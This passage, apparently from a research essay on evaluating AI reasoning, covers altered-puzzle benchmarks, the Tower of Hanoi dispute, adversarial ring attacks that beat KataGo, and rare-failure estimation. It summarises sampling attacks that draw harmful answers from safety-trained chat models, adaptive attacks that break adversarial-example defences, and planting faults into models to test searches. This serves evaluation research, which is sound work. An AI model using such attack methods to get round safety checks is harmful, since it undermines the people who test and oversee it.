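The question has to ask for the smallest number of crossings. If it asked only how the farmer can get everything across, the old solution would still work. The altered puzzle is also easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain why a model solves the original but fails the altered one.

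*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial versions of famous puzzles. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, often in ways that suggested they were recalling the originals.

### Simple and hard edits to competition problems

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated the two kinds of change by making both to the same problems. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solves the simple edit but not the hard one. Both edits change the answer and keep the wording close to the original. These are some of the scores, in per cent, without tools:

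| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The original asks for the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. Any of the ten people can go second, with their two neighbours in either order, so 20 orders work and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard edit wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of those 10, it treated the problem as the original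 one and answered 1/12.

The drops on hard edits may not come only from reliance on old methods, because these edits also require more difficult mathematics. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each model to problems it had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. With samples this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and from 9% to 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

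Even if the 40% figure is right, it accounts for only about half of o1-mini's drop. The model's score fell by 15.8 points from the original problems to the hard edits. It got 21.5% of the hard edits wrong, and 40% of that is 8.6 points.

Some of these errors have little to do with the mathematics. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, while its hard edit changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found both solutions to the new equation, 10 and 13, but answered with both, as the original problem required.

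Showing the large commercial models the original problem and its solution corrected 24% to 40% of their errors on hard edits, but it also caused new errors equal in number to 18% to 40% of the earlier ones. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't measure the performance of current models.

### Arithmetic in base nine

An earlier version of the idea keeps the question and changes a background assumption. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a task as a function $f_w(x)$ that turns an input $x$ into an answer under a set of assumptions $w$. For addition, $w$ can be the number base:

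$$f_{\text{base ten}}(35+46) = 81, \qquad f_{\text{base nine}}(35+46) = 82.$$

In base nine, a column produces a carry when its sum reaches nine instead of ten. The sum 5 + 6 is eleven, or one nine and two units, so the adder writes 2 and carries 1. A model that has learned the general rule for carrying only needs to replace ten with nine.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports tests of this kind, which it calls counterfactual tasks. According to the survey, the paper used 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. The models did substantially worse under the unusual assumptions but usually better than chance, so they had some of the ability being tested.

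The study also used a control, the counterfactual comprehension check, to test whether the model understood the changed condition. For base nine, a tester could ask which number follows 18. The answer is 20, and a model that says 19 hasn't understood the condition. GPT-4 usually did well on these checks, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance. But a model that passes the check may still fail to apply the condition reliably through a whole calculation, just as a person who understands base nine may calculate in base ten out of habit.

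These results are now mainly of historical interest, but more recent work shows a similar effect. *MemoReason* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about documents with their answers about fictitious versions that have different names and numbers. All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when the correct answer changed, but only three did when it stayed the same. This suggests that remembered facts interfere with the models' use of the document, since unfamiliar names alone should cause trouble in both cases.

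### Familiar puzzles with one changed condition

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test built from children's puzzles and brain teasers. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. Each altered problem had to look like its original, have only one reasonable answer and need a completely different approach.

In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

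On the text problems, o1's score fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek R1's from 86% to 23%. Models did worst when the altered problem had no solution, with none scoring above 15%.

A model might assume that an altered problem contains a typing error, since asking when two cars will meet implies that they do. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on altered problems to 41%, but the average drop across models only shrank from 52 points to 47. Assumed typing errors therefore explain only a small part of the drop, although the instruction isn't a perfect control, because a model could take "the problems are correct" to mean that each has a solution. The instruction also made some models too literal, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

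*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which require an inventive reading, with look-alikes that have no trick. For example, a genuine riddle might ask what has hands but can't clap (a clock), while a look-alike might ask what has hands and can clap. Models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes.

Part of this gap probably exists because the genuine riddles were too easy for the models. Models that could recite more of these riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them. The models' reasoning is better evidence of misapplied habits than the gap is. They looked for an inventive answer in about half of the look-alikes, even though the right answers were literal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, switched to literal reasoning for the large majority of look-alikes, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third. The weakness therefore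 persisted into 2026, but its severity varied widely between models.

Psychologists call the habit of sticking with a familiar method the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it in medicine by changing a few details of a case so that the familiar diagnosis becomes wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, still gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some models that were less accurate on ordinary cases.

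### The Illusion of Thinking

Altered puzzles can also mislead the tester, as a dispute over an Apple paper shows. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made familiar puzzles larger without changing their rules. A model with a general procedure should still solve them, at least until the answer gets too long.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. Moving $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In another puzzle, River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a shared boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

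The main tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude and R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With more disks, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Near the point of collapse, models started writing less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

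#### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With room for $k$ people in the boat, a solution exists only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k-1.$$

The original tests used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. The models scored zero on these puzzles, which are impossible to solve because a three-person boat can get at most five pairs across.

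The reply also argued that long answers run into output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a complete list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. This is a good reason to discard the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain the collapse, because a list for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped early because the answer was getting long.

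Stopping early would produce incomplete lists of moves, but the models also made wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

As with long sums, occasional slips could still produce a sudden collapse. With a 1% chance of a slip at each move, a model would solve the puzzle in 73% of attempts with five disks, 8% with eight, and almost never with ten. But a constant rate of slips doesn't explain why Claude's first error came before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its output, so random sampling wasn't the cause, but imprecise execution could still be.

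Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Since this is a standard textbook program, the models may have remembered it. The result shows that they could state a general procedure, even though they couldn't carry it out over hundreds of moves in the original experiment.

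#### The revised paper and the re-runs

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They attribute the first change to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics", but the River Crossing puzzles they removed had no solution. They maintain that their main finding stands because models failed with only three pairs.

They also defend their finding that models did no better when the prompt included an algorithm. Critics had objected that the models had already learned the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, and again the models didn't improve. However, the algorithm for this puzzle consists only of trying possible moves and backtracking when they fail. The model still has to do nearly all the work of finding a solution, so this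 experiment is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits weren't the only problem.

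In River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This is at most a partial rebuttal, because those puzzles are easy. One pair can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule. For 100 pairs, this takes 99 crossings over and 98 back, all following the same pattern. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three people, although the solutions are far shorter.

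Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty when the boat held two people, the setting in which the earlier models had failed with three pairs. So even in 2025, the failure that Shojaee and colleagues still rely on did not occur in all reasoning models.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on larger puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The tested models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025. None of these results shows where models of late 2026 would fail.

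### Checking the test before blaming the model

Several of these disputes could have been avoided by checking the problems first.

Testers should use a program to check that each puzzle has a solution before giving it to a model. With six pairs, River Crossing has only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ arrangements of people and boat, so a computer can search them all in moments. If testers include impossible problems on purpose, as in RoR-Bench, the grader has to accept "no solution" as correct.

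**Ambiguity.** A small edit can be clear in one language and ambiguous in another. The Chinese text of the problem about two cars is clear, but the English translation has them travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other. A comprehension check helps here too. In one attempt at River Crossing with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the rule was unclear to it and then rejected a legal move. Unexpected answers can also reveal a second valid reading. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) rewrote the problem when this happened in *PHANTOM RECALL*, a test with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

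Someone other than a problem's author should work out the answer independently. Huang and colleagues did this, then rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. The grading must also match the instructions. Lawsen notes that a prompt for one of the Apple puzzles asked for the shortest solution, while the grader accepted any valid one. A model could have wasted effort looking for the shortest solution, which is harder than finding a valid one.

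The tester should estimate the length of a complete answer, add a generous allowance for reasoning, and keep the total well below the output limit. Small puzzles can be enough. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses at most eight disks, the range in which Shojaee and colleagues had reported an almost complete collapse. At 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. It also helps to record whether the model made a wrong move or merely stopped. Asking for a program instead of a list saves space, but it only tests whether the model knows the procedure, not whether it can carry it out.

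People should attempt the same problems as the model, with the same wording, and with pen and paper if the model can write out its reasoning. On altered classic puzzles, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that people did significantly better than the models. Human answers also help find faulty problems. If most careful people give the same "wrong" answer, the tester should suspect the wording or the answer key before counting that answer against a model.

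## What a counterexample shows about the procedure inside

One valid failure refutes the claim that a model is right on its whole domain. People often go further and conclude that the model relies on a collection of heuristics. That conclusion needs more evidence, because the same wrong answer could come from a model that

- follows a general procedure for a narrower domain than the one tested,
- follows the correct procedure but sometimes slips,
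- follows the correct procedure but runs out of capacity or computation, or
- computes the right answer in one part of the network, which another part then overrides.

### Failing despite having the method

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They define performance as how well its behaviour meets that standard in a given test. They argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, but rarely consider that it can fail despite having it.

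One cause of such failures is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. In a study by Hu and Frank, asking models which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question requires judging grammar, which is a separate skill from assigning higher probability to grammatical sentences.

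Researchers can disagree about which demands are extra. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. A useful control would be to ask the model which letter comes two places after O in the shuffled alphabet. If it can't answer that, its failure on the puzzle is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

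Interference inside the network can also cause wrong answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. During training, a network can form a circuit that computes the answer correctly while memorised answers to the training problems still distort the network's output. This lowers its test score until further training removes the memorised answers. A counterexample found before then would come from a network that already contained a general procedure.

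Since competence refers to ideal conditions, a defender could excuse any failure by saying that conditions weren't ideal. Millière and Rathkopf allow this excuse only if the failure is caused by parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. The five-column adder's failure does count against its competence, because the carry check that fails on long runs of nines is the same one it uses to get nearly every other sum right.

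### A systematic method with a false assumption

If KataGo's network counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring, as Wu suspects, its failure also comes from the part that normally succeeds. But that wouldn't make its method a lookup table. A comment in the same forum thread compares the error to one that programmers make when they write a routine like this:

```
count(stone, previous):
    total = number of empty points next to stone
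    for each touching stone of the same colour, except previous:
        total = total + count(that stone, stone)
    return total
```

If no two stones share a liberty, the routine gives the right total for every group that branches like a tree, including shapes that nobody has played. The routine never stops on a ring, but a network would stop with a total that is too high, because it has a fixed number of layers. The programmer can fix the routine by keeping a list of the stones already counted and skipping them.

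A lookup table would also fail on unfamiliar trees. This routine applies a correct rule to an unlimited number of groups but assumes that no group loops back on itself.

Whether a program with this method has the concept of a liberty depends partly on how strictly one defines the concept. One participant in the thread argued that KataGo had learned a different concept, which almost always agrees with the real one in normal play. A more practical question, raised in the post that started the discussion, is whether KataGo has the right concepts apart from one or two bugs, or whether each repair would just leave another weakness to find. New ring attacks kept working after retraining, which seems to favor the second possibility. However, the retrained network might still count in the old way, with exceptions for the kinds of ring it has seen.

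### Evidence that separates the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns of failure:

| Explanation | What the failures have in common | Repeated attempts | More computation | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of heuristics | Several unrelated groups of failures | Usually fail again | Helps only if it brings in another method | Repairing one group leaves the others |
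| Systematic method with a false assumption | All break the same assumption | Fail again | Helps only if it brings in another method | New inputs that break the assumption also fail |
| Correct method with slips | Many steps, or steps where slips are likely | Often succeed | Helps if the model checks its work | A majority vote over several attempts is more accurate |
| Correct method, too little capacity or computation | Long or large inputs | Fail again well past the limit | Helps if computation is what runs out | Smaller inputs with the same structure succeed |
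| Correct method, overridden | Resemble something the model has memorised | Often fail again | May help | Disguising the input or switching off the other part improves accuracy |

No single column of the table is enough. Slips can cluster where a task is sensitive to small errors. In long addition, for example, some large models' errors clustered at digit positions where the sum was near the threshold for carrying. Attention glitches, which are memory errors in small transformers, recur when the model is given the same sequence again, but they have no obvious feature in common.

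A majority vote over repeated attempts can detect slips. If a model errs independently in 20% of attempts, a majority of five attempts is right at least 94% of the time. But if a fixed shortcut causes the failure, all five attempts give the same wrong answer. When the model's output is deterministic, the tester should instead change details that shouldn't matter. The five-column adder still fails if the start of its failing sum changes, as in 7,061,999,999 + 1,111,000,001, because the run of nines remains.

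Slips can't explain KataGo's losses. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the team that attacked KataGo, puts the program's rating at about 5200 and Kellin Pelrine's at about 2300. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 2,900 points lower should score an average of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2900/400}} \approx 5.6\times10^{-8}$$

points per game, or about one win in 18 million games. KataGo's rating already reflects its ordinary mistakes, yet Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot by building rings.

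The effect of more computation is harder to interpret. Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model that can repeat part of its internal calculation before answering. It had to complete a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more. They conclude that the model was able to solve the problem all along. One sentence with two plausible answers is weak evidence for this, because any change from the wrong answer had to be to the right one. The model's scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with more repetitions, which is stronger evidence.

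In Go, extra computation mostly means more search, which can prevent a loss even when the network still evaluates the ring incorrectly. So even if more search had stopped all of KataGo's losses, that would have been poor evidence that the network has learned the concept.

Predicting new failures is the most demanding test, because many explanations can fit failures already seen. Wu's explanation predicted well what would happen with other programs and with edited rings. A false assumption about loops explains these results better than slips or a correct method that something else overrides. However, the gift exploit shows that KataGo has at least one unrelated weakness.

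The override explanation is more plausible for the language models that failed on altered puzzles. A model that answers seven crossings when five are enough may be able to solve the new puzzle, but recall the old answer first. To check this, the tester could keep the rules and replace the farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage with unfamiliar objects. If the model now answers five, it already had a working method but didn't use it when the story was familiar.

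### The claim that a concept is missing

Russell says in the interview that the Go programs "have not learned the most basic concept in Go", namely what a group is and whether it is alive or dead. He suggests they may have learned "many fragmentary approximations" that cover typical cases. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, he says more cautiously that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory, because programs may fail in situations that differ from their training data.

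The first claim is right if having the concept means judging every group correctly, or at least every group that an amateur can judge. The losses aren't enough to establish the suggestion about fragments. Russell notes that different teams' programs make the same basic mistake. If each program had its own collection of separate rules, one might expect them to make different mistakes, as the 100 copies of BERT did. A shared mistake is consistent with a single method that this kind of training tends to produce, although programs trained in similar ways could also learn similar collections of rules.

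Russell extends the argument to language models. In December 2022, ChatGPT said that an elephant is bigger than a cat. When then asked which is not bigger than the other, it said that neither is bigger. Russell says in the interview that such models probably don't know anything at all. This inference is much weaker than the one about Go, because the second question is oddly worded and a single pair of answers doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge, made a slip or misread the question. In his Senate testimony, Russell accepts that the evidence is anecdotal.

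In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus (2023), a scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, says he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on massive data. He takes Pelrine's victory as a reminder that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. The victory does show that strong results in ordinary games don't guarantee that they will. But almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that no one has seen before, and KataGo plays most of these extremely well, so it does generalise to new positions, though not reliably to those with large rings.

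### Gaps that training has little reason to close

Others see rare gaps as the normal result of limited data and capacity. Wu argues that a more complex method for counting around rings wouldn't be worth the extra capacity while rings are so rare. Suppose a ring matters in one game in 1,000, and counting correctly would raise KataGo's chance of winning that game by 50 percentage points. Its overall win rate would then rise by 0.05 points. If the same capacity could add 0.1 points elsewhere, it would tend to go there under training that rewards winning.

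This explains why the network might lack a correct method for rings, but it isn't a reason to think the network has one. It also leaves out a difference in how people learn. Large rings are rare in human games too, but amateurs can defend them using what they know about ordinary captures.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues make a related case for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for something else, then labelled the pictures with the mistaken answers. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled a cat. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the correct label, even though they mean nothing to people.

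On this view, a classifier fooled by an altered picture may have learned a real regularity in its data. It fails by human standards because training rewarded any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people use that pattern. This defence is weaker for Go and arithmetic, where the rules determine the right answer and human perception plays no part. But in Go, a partial count of liberties is also a useful predictor, and an adversary can win by creating positions where that count gives the wrong answer.

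### Comparing the failure with human error

People also fail on inputs chosen to defeat them. Most readers struggle to understand "The boy whom the teacher whom the parents liked praised smiled", although they know every rule of grammar it uses. They run out of working memory, but with pen and paper they can work out who smiled.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for such limits, as psychologists do with infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Allowing for limits can also confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might have prevented it from speaking, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned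 some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

The first of Firestone's three recommendations for fairer comparisons is to give the machine human limits. One team searched for altered pictures that would fool classifiers even after passing through a model of the human retina. An altered picture of a cat that the classifiers labeled a dog also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

He also suggests testing people under the machine's limits. Some classifiers label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would normally describe the pattern differently, but the classifier can only output labels from a fixed list. When people also had to choose from such labels, their choices matched the classifier's more often than chance.

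A fair comparison between people and image classifiers sometimes needs different tests for each. People recognise a small piece of a picture well until it shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Classifiers' accuracy fell gradually on the same pieces, but showed a similar sharp drop on pieces selected for the classifiers.

Most of these allowances make KataGo look worse when applied to Go. It receives the whole board as input, can choose any legal move and examines far more positions than a person can. Yet Tseng and colleagues judge that human amateurs can easily defend against the same attacks.

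The best reply to the comparison with human error is that a person who loses a ring of stones through inattention can usually avoid the same mistake in the next game. Someone can tell a novice, "If your stones surround an enemy group, capture it before your own stones run out of liberties." The advice works because the novice already understands groups, liberties and capture, and only has to apply them to an unusual shape. KataGo kept losing rings when it was given far more search, and even after training on many examples.

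The comparison isn't entirely fair, since KataGo can't receive advice in words. A tester can give a language model the same hint they would give a person. When Yan and colleagues told o1 to follow the literal wording of altered puzzles, it did only modestly better. That makes simple inattention a less likely explanation for most of its failures, although the hint didn't say which condition had changed.

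*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human ability. The claim that amateurs would almost always defend correctly is the researchers' judgement of these positions, not the result of a controlled experiment. To check it, a tester could show amateurs who have never heard of the attack the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have saved the ring, and give half of them the sentence of advice. If the uninformed players often lost the ring too, KataGo's first loss would look more like an ordinary human oversight, and the difference would be that people are easier to teach to avoid the next one.

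## What surviving a strong search shows

When a search finds no counterexample, the model may have a general procedure, or the search may have missed the model's failures. How much the result supports the first explanation depends on how the search chose its inputs and whether it would have found a failure if one existed.

### No failures in random tests

For random tests, a simple formula gives the answer. If a model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs from some source, the chance that $N$ independent inputs produce no failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

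$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

A tester who sees no failures in $N$ trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/N$.

Ten thousand correct sums put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. The five-column adder's error rate of $2.25 \times 10^{-5}$ is 13 times lower, so this result can't rule out that adder. The tester needs about 133,000 sums to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of its errors.

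The limit holds only for inputs from the same source as the test inputs. If a second source makes no input more than $k$ times as likely as the first does, the limit for the second source is $3k/N$. For someone whose work makes some sums ten times as common as in the test, the limit could be ten times as high. An adversary can submit the same sum every time. Since there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of 10-digit numbers, $k$ is then $10^{20}$ and the limit is useless.

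If a model's answers vary at random, the tester also needs many attempts at each input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

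Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the second figure. If it flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the chat model never gave a harmful one. The corresponding figure for Olmo-3-7B was 17.9%, so the judge can't have made mistakes that often for every model.

### Why a directed search gives no such limit

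A directed search uses earlier results to choose later inputs, so the inputs don't come from a fixed source and the $3/N$ rule doesn't apply. An adversary could try a million sums with runs of at most four nines, and the five-column adder would get them all right.

Searches also miss failures known to exist. For example, a weak attack found far fewer failures in the chess model trained on Lichess games than a stronger attack did.

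Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark that shows how often searches miss counterexamples that exist. They ran small language models on 4.3 billion random texts and selected outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion. They then gave two gradient-guided searches only 65,536 runs of the model to find texts that produce each output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs, these searches often found no such text, even though such texts existed.

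### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a general account of when passing a test is evidence for a claim. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) argues that a claim hasn't passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. Mayo (2024) defines a test's severity as the probability that it would have found the claim flawed if and only if the claim is flawed.

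By this standard, the list of 45 sums that covers every possible run of nines can be a more severe test than 10,000 random sums. The list is certain to expose the five-column adder, while the random sums have about a 20% chance of exposing it.

But the list might have almost no chance of revealing a different fault, such as a network that fails when the two numbers are equal. So how severe the test is depends on the fault. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, allows for this by asking whether a test would have found the claim false "or specifically flawed". Anyone reporting an unsuccessful search should say which faults it could have found.

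Severity can also feed into a judgement about how likely a fault is. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain fault, and the search would find it with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the chance of the fault falls to

$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

With $d = 0.2$, this is 44%, only slightly below the starting figure of 50%. With $d = 0.95$, it is about 5%. The starting figure is arbitrary, and Mayo wouldn't put it this way, because she distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones. The calculation still shows that surviving a weak search should change our confidence very little.

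A sceptic can always say that the model has some fault that no search so far would have found. Mayo (2021), replying to the philosopher Alan Chalmers, argues that this kind of objection would make it impossible to support any true hypothesis. She calls a rival hypothesis "rigged" if it is defined so that it must agree with the results of any test the original hypothesis passes. The objection is much better when it names a specific fault. "The network checks only six columns" is not rigged, because it predicts that the network will fail on a sum that anyone can try.

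### Planting faults to measure a search

Testers usually don't know the probability that their search would find a fault, but they can estimate it by planting faults on purpose:

1. List the kinds of fault that the search should find, such as shortcuts that fail beyond various lengths.
2. Make copies of the model and train one fault into each. Check that the copies still do as well as the original on ordinary tests.
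3. Mix these with unaltered copies and give them to searchers who don't know which are which. Allow the same time and compute as for the real search.
4. Record which faults they find, and how rare each one was.

If the searchers find all 20 planted faults, the $3/N$ rule gives a lower limit of about 85% on their probability of finding another fault of the same kind. If they find only 12, their failure to find any in the real model is much weaker evidence that it has none.

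The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than faults that arose on their own. A known natural fault makes a better test when one is available. In Go, a tester could first run a new search against the June 2022 version of KataGo, which misjudges rings of stones. If the search can't beat that network, its failure to beat a repaired one is little evidence that the repair worked.

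Planted faults also show whether combining two searches is worthwhile. If each misses 30% of the faults, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent, but 30% when they miss the same ones. Two searches are more likely to find faults the other misses if they depend on different things. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that an optimiser can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the best solution. More compute may help with the second problem but not the first.

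Testers should report how much compute they used and how the results changed as they used more. A long period without progress isn't a safe reason to stop searching, since the original KataGo adversary went through one before its breakthrough.

### Defences that new attacks broke

Research on image classifiers shows that people easily overestimate how strong their own searches are. Many researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples, tested them against existing attacks and reported success, but others then broke the defences with stronger attacks.

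A defence can disable the search without removing the failures. For example, rounding every pixel value makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in, even if many altered pictures still fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for adaptive attacks that use everything the attacker knows about the finished defence.

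The paper also recommends combining attacks by using the most effective one for each picture. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of pictures, with no overlap. Its accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but 20% against an adversary who can use both.

Even developers who followed the advice to attack adaptively often failed to find the weakness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences that the developers had tried to evaluate with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. The defences weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show that nearly all defences fail, but it is a good reason to give little weight to a developer's own unsuccessful attack and to ask someone else to try.

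Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. The later work on Go qualifies this, because automated training found a new way to beat the final program in the nine-round repair experiment. People still had to choose the training schedule but didn't have to think of the strategy.

Some defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists attacks on these defences, including the Shadow Attack. No attack can contradict a valid proof, so an attacker has to use changes that the proof doesn't cover or exploit a difference between the proof and the program that runs.

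### Estimating failures too rare to see

A tester may be able to estimate a failure rate without seeing a failure. Ten thousand random sums contain 100,000 columns, enough to measure how often a column produces a carry and how often it sums to nine. A tester who knows that the adder checks five columns can multiply these frequencies to estimate its error rate, even if the adder got all 10,000 sums right.

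Wu and Hilton tried to do something similar with language models whose methods they didn't know. One of their techniques records the network's internal activations just before the output for $n$ random texts. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and combines every $a$ with every $b$. The estimate is

$$\frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ for which } a_i + b_j \text{ produces the output}}{n^2}.$$

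With $n = 65{,}536$, this gives 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which doesn't follow from their being uncorrelated.

The alternative was to search for texts that produce the output and correct for how the search chose them, using the same kind of weighting as for the adder's error rate. Wu and Hilton found this more accurate overall, but they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error didn't work for estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice.

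Wu and Hilton also explain why searching can't always work. SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Treating its output as random gives a good estimate of how often a given string occurs, about once in $2^{256}$ inputs. But even the strongest practical search wouldn't find an input that produces that string, although the probability isn't zero.

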